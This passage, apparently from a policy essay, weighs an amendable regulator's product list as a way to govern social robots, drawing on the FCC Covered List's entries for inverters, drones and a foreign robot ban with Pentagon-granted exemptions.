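The third option is a list of product types that a regulator can amend. The FCC's Covered List shows how quickly this can work. The agency's first definition of power inverters, which convert current from solar panels for the grid, confused the industry, and the FCC replaced it 23 days later. The entry on drones has been updated four times since the FCC added it in December 2025, and now exempts toy drones. A privacy regulator with the same power could add talking toys or companion glasses within weeks of seeing a problem.

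That speed can hurt companies. The robot ban took effect the day the FCC announced it, so a new model already in a warehouse but still awaiting approval could not go on sale. The power to make exceptions can also serve other aims, such as bringing manufacturing to the United States. The Pentagon alone decides which foreign-made robots to exempt, and applicants must submit a plan for moving production there. Schock (2026), in *US-Saugroboter-Bann*, counted 13 exempted robot makers by the end of October, of which only Matic sells robot vacuums.

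A list would therefore suit social robots best if the statute limited the regulator's discretion. The statute could specify which harms justify adding a product, require public comment first, and give makers time to adapt except in emergencies. The regulator could then name tabletop companions like ElliQ on the list without settling what "social" means for every machine. But the more the statute based listing on harms, the harder it would be for the regulator to justify leaving out a smart speaker that caused the same harms.
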